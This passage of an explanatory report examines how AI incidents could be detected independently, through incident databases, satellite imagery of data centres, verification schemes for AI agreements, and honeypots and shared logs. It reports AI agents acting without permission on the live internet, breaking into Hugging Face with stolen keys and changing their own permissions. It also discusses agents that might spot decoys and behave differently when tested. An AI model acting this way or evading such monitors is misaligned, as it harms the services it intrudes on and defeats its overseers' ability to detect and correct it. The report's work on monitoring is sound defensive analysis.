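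Developers cannot stop users from posting, but the Observatory depends on two of them to operate. X, which controls access to the posts, belongs to the same group of companies as the developer of Grok, a chatbot that appears in some of the incidents. Anthropic supplies the model that scores the posts, including those about its own products.

The UK AI Security Institute funded the prototype and the writing of the study. The institute would have little reason to hide misbehaviour by American models, but it runs its own tests of them, and during those tests in July two models acted without permission on the live internet. The Observatory would not count a case like that because it excludes experiments. This makes sense for a study of everyday use, but it means the Observatory cannot serve as a check on the institute.

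A system like this could in principle detect an incident within minutes, whereas the EU's rules give developers days to report one. But the public did not learn the July figures until the end of August.

### Databases built from the news

The AI Incident Database collects published reports of harm involving AI, groups those about the same event and gives each event a number. By late 2026 the numbers had reached about 1,700. Incident 1697 concerns a former police officer in California who reportedly used a network of licence-plate cameras to track a woman he was seeing and her other partners. Nothing suggests that the cameras malfunctioned. The harm came from the person using them, so the incident would fall outside the scope of a system for detecting runaway AI agents.

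The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger monitor. Software gathers news articles about AI, groups those that cover the same event, and classifies each event as an incident, a hazard or neither. Another program writes a short justification. In autumn 2026 the OECD listed about 18,700 incidents and hazards, eleven times as many as the AI Incident Database. The two differ in what they collect and count, so the gap is weak evidence of how often AI causes harm. The OECD warns that the entries do not represent its official views or those of its members.

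One entry, OECD's *AI Data Centers Cause Global Heat Islands, Impacting Millions*, reports research led by the University of Cambridge, which found that data centres raise the temperature around them by up to 9 °C and affect more than 340 million people. The software classified this as an AI incident because the development and use of AI harm the environment. That may well be a serious problem, but no AI system made a mistake or disobeyed anyone, and the same computers would give off about as much heat doing other work, such as weather forecasting.

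The counting unit varies just as much. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) records the Observatory's July total of more than 300 separate cases as a single incident. Its automatic justification lists injury to people through cyberattacks among the harms, although the Observatory said that most of its cases had caused no significant harm in the real world. The OECD entry relies on the Observatory's figures, so the two count as one source.

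The OECD notes that AI incidents have received more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share depends more on what editors choose to cover than on how AI systems behave. An agent that quietly changes its own permissions is unlikely to make the news, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues found only a small fraction of their cases in the AI Incident Database. Entries there can also take weeks or months to appear.

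Other projects analyse the same material further. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database's reports into categories, and describes a pilot study that compared eight models with two expert reviewers. Better sorting makes the data more useful, but it cannot add incidents that no newspaper covered. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* applies a warning method from intelligence work to the summer's break-ins, "as reported by" the companies and the British institute. Its judgement is independent of the developers, but it still depends on them for evidence.

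These databases therefore contain nothing that could contradict a company's statement when it is the only source for the news, but they do preserve it. The AI Incident Database groups four reports on the British institute's tests under one number, including the detail that Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. Readers can compare such reports to see where accounts differ or change, which would help in a case like Anthropic's, whose explanation of its own incidents changed between July and September.

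### Data centres seen from above

Satellite images come closer to independent radiation monitoring, because a data centre's owner cannot stop a satellite from passing over it. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists used such images to check what two companies had said or had permission to do.

Analysts look for large buildings with flat roofs, electrical substations, rows of backup generators and cooling fans. Images with a resolution of 50 cm or better show most of these. Free images from the European Sentinel satellites have a resolution of 10 m, so they show roads and foundations but not generators. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre.

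The first case was a 100-megawatt data centre that the company Khazna is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that work had begun, and a Sentinel image from the day before shows the ground already disturbed. On 21 April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete. FAS points out that an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations. That image is not conclusive because it was taken 18 days before the announcement, but another from 22 August, four months after the announcement, shows steelwork that was only nearing completion. FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures".

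The images also made the original schedule look unrealistic. Khazna had said the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but in April 2025 it gave December 2026 as the end date for an initial phase. That is 26 months after construction began, within the 18 to 30 months that FAS considers normal.

According to FAS, the AI company xAI received permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, but photographs taken from an aeroplane in spring 2025 showed 35. Residents complained, and xAI began removing the extra ones. It later received a permit for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 showed 12. Outsiders compared a count with a legal limit and the company changed what it was doing, which did not happen in any of the Russian radiation cases. But the permit gave them an exact number to check, which incident reports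 seldom do.

### Capacity but not incidents

Cooling equipment gives a rough estimate of how much power a site can use, since nearly all of that power ends up as heat. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, used this method to estimate 200 to 500 megawatts for Colossus, and the published figure is 300. At 200,000 chips, 300 megawatts is 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. At that rate, Epoch's range would fit about 130,000 to 330,000 chips. This is precise enough to tell a giant site from a small one, but not to check closely a company's claim about how many chips it has.

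FAS also used the substations as more direct evidence. The local utility had marked a planned 150-megawatt substation on a satellite image, and a third substation of about the same size appeared later. FAS concluded that the third would also supply about 150 megawatts, which matched the utility's announcement of an additional 150 megawatts.

These estimates show what a site could do but almost nothing about what happens inside it. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If each had kept four chips fully busy, at 1.5 kilowatts per chip, they would have used about 4 megawatts, or 1.4% of the power of a site like Colossus. Normal changes in customer demand would easily hide that. An ordinary satellite photograph taken during the attack would show the same roofs and fans as on any other day.

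Thermal images could show whether a site is running. SatVu's HotSat-2 satellite, launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 m, and FAS thinks heat from roofs, chillers and substations could be visible at that resolution. Clouds, smaller data centres in ordinary buildings and indoor cooling equipment would still cause problems. FAS also doubts that analysts could find an unknown data centre from images alone, because its buildings may look like any other industrial site.

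Satellite images are independent of the company being photographed and usually of the country it is in. But commercial satellite operators work under government licences, so a government might be able to restrict images of one of its own AI companies to protect it. Satellites from several countries make this harder, just as foreign air samplers make it harder for a state to hide a radiation release.

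### Verification without the suspected state's consent

Researchers have proposed ways to check whether states are keeping to an agreement on AI. No such agreement is in force, and the proposals mostly concern rules on large data centres and training runs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods, five of which need little or no access from the suspected state. The table lists these five and the ways the paper suggests a state could evade them. The last column is a judgement of what each method could reveal about an incident rather than a forbidden data centre.

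| Method | What it could detect | How a state could evade it | Use after an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Undeclared data centres, from their appearance or heat | Build underground, or pump the heat into a large body of water | Almost none |
| Energy monitoring | Power use typical of many AI chips | Place the data centre at a power plant | Almost none |
| Customs data | Unusual imports of chips and equipment | Use local or older chips | None |
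| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of AI hardware | Buy through shell companies | None |
| Whistleblowers | Anything insiders know | Keep the staff small and secretive | High, if an insider talks |

A state might have to use espionage to get another country's electricity data without its consent, as Wasil and colleagues point out. They put the largest training runs of 2024 at about 10²⁵ calculations. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in practice, 200,000 chips perform 8 × 10¹⁹ and would finish such a run in about 35 hours. Even an accurate monthly electricity total could not distinguish those hours from ordinary use.

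Of the five, only whistleblowers could describe an incident directly. Reuters relied on two anonymous sources when it reported how late OpenAI had noticed the Hugging Face attack. Money can encourage insiders to come forward. In one case that Wasil and colleagues cite, the American authorities awarded $83 million to three people who had exposed the misuse of customers' funds at the bank Merrill Lynch, which settled for $415 million. But a company or government can dispute an insider's testimony more easily than a filter that any laboratory can measure again.

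*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets a higher standard, in which a state should be able to confirm which models, data and code another state has used. It proposes six layers of verification: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure properties such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The paper's summary describes only national intelligence as something a state may be able to do alone, and treats satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements.

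The two papers disagree less than they appear to. Any state can pay a foreign informant, and observing a national grid from outside requires no access. Protecting informants at home requires their own government to take part, and metering power inside a data centre requires access to the site. Methods that need no cooperation are enough to raise suspicion about a large hidden site, but proving what the site had done would require the cooperative ones.

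Other countries would also have trouble checking a government's claim that its spies had detected an AI accident abroad, even if it were true. The CTBTO avoids this problem by giving all its members the same signed data. Baker and colleagues also note that a state's refusal to cooperate with inspectors could count as evidence against it, as it can in nuclear non-proliferation. No such rule applied in 2019, when Russia's radionuclide stations stopped sending data and Moscow could say that sending it was voluntary.

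Most of the six layers that Baker and colleagues describe need more research. They would also exclude many incidents, because they cover the use of thousands of chips for several months. The Hugging Face intrusion, for example, lasted about two days.

### Decoys and shared logs

After the break-ins of summer 2026, developers tightened the limits on their agents. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. The closest counterpart to a network of air samplers would be internet sensors that AI developers do not own.

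Security teams already use decoys, often called honeypots, to study human attackers. A decoy is a computer or account that looks real but has no genuine users, so any visit is suspicious. It is like a radiation sampler in a place with very low background radiation, though a decoy's background is not zero, because search engines and criminals' programs constantly probe the whole internet. To test a visitor, a decoy might display an instruction that a simple scanning program would ignore and a language model might follow, or ask a question in plain English and time the answer. A quick, fluent answer would suggest a model, although a person could be using one to reply.

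The placement of decoys would matter as much as that of dose-rate stations. If 10,000 decoys stood among 200 million internet addresses, an agent that contacted 1,000 addresses at random would have about a 5% chance of reaching one. But the agents in the 2026 incidents went to well-known services that held software, data or access keys. A fake key stored among real ones at such a service would be a better sensor than an isolated server, because nobody has a legitimate reason to use it and any attempt would alert its owner. OpenAI's agents used stolen keys in May and July, and a fake one among them could have raised an alarm.

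An agent that recognises a decoy might avoid it, or might conclude that it is being tested and behave differently. If decoy designs became public, developers could also train their models to spot them, deliberately or by accident. Like a server log, a decoy would rarely show whose model had visited it.

Shared logs would help victims detect activity that spans several services. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents used accounts at four services besides Hugging Face, and each service could examine only its own records. If the five had compared access times, network addresses and keys, they might have found, before OpenAI said so, that the same visitor had reached several of them. Banks and other industries already share signs of attack through joint centres, and a centre for AI incidents could work similarly.

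EURDEP offers a partial model. Its members agreed on a common format, kept control of their own data and gave every contributor full access. Web logs are harder to share because they contain information about ordinary users. Companies could instead exchange coded fingerprints of keys and addresses, and reveal the details only when two fingerprints matched. They would also need to discount visitors that reach everyone, such as search engines, just as EURDEP's users have to allow for rain. A company that sent in its records would learn whether the same intruder had visited others, which Hugging Face did not know on 16 July.
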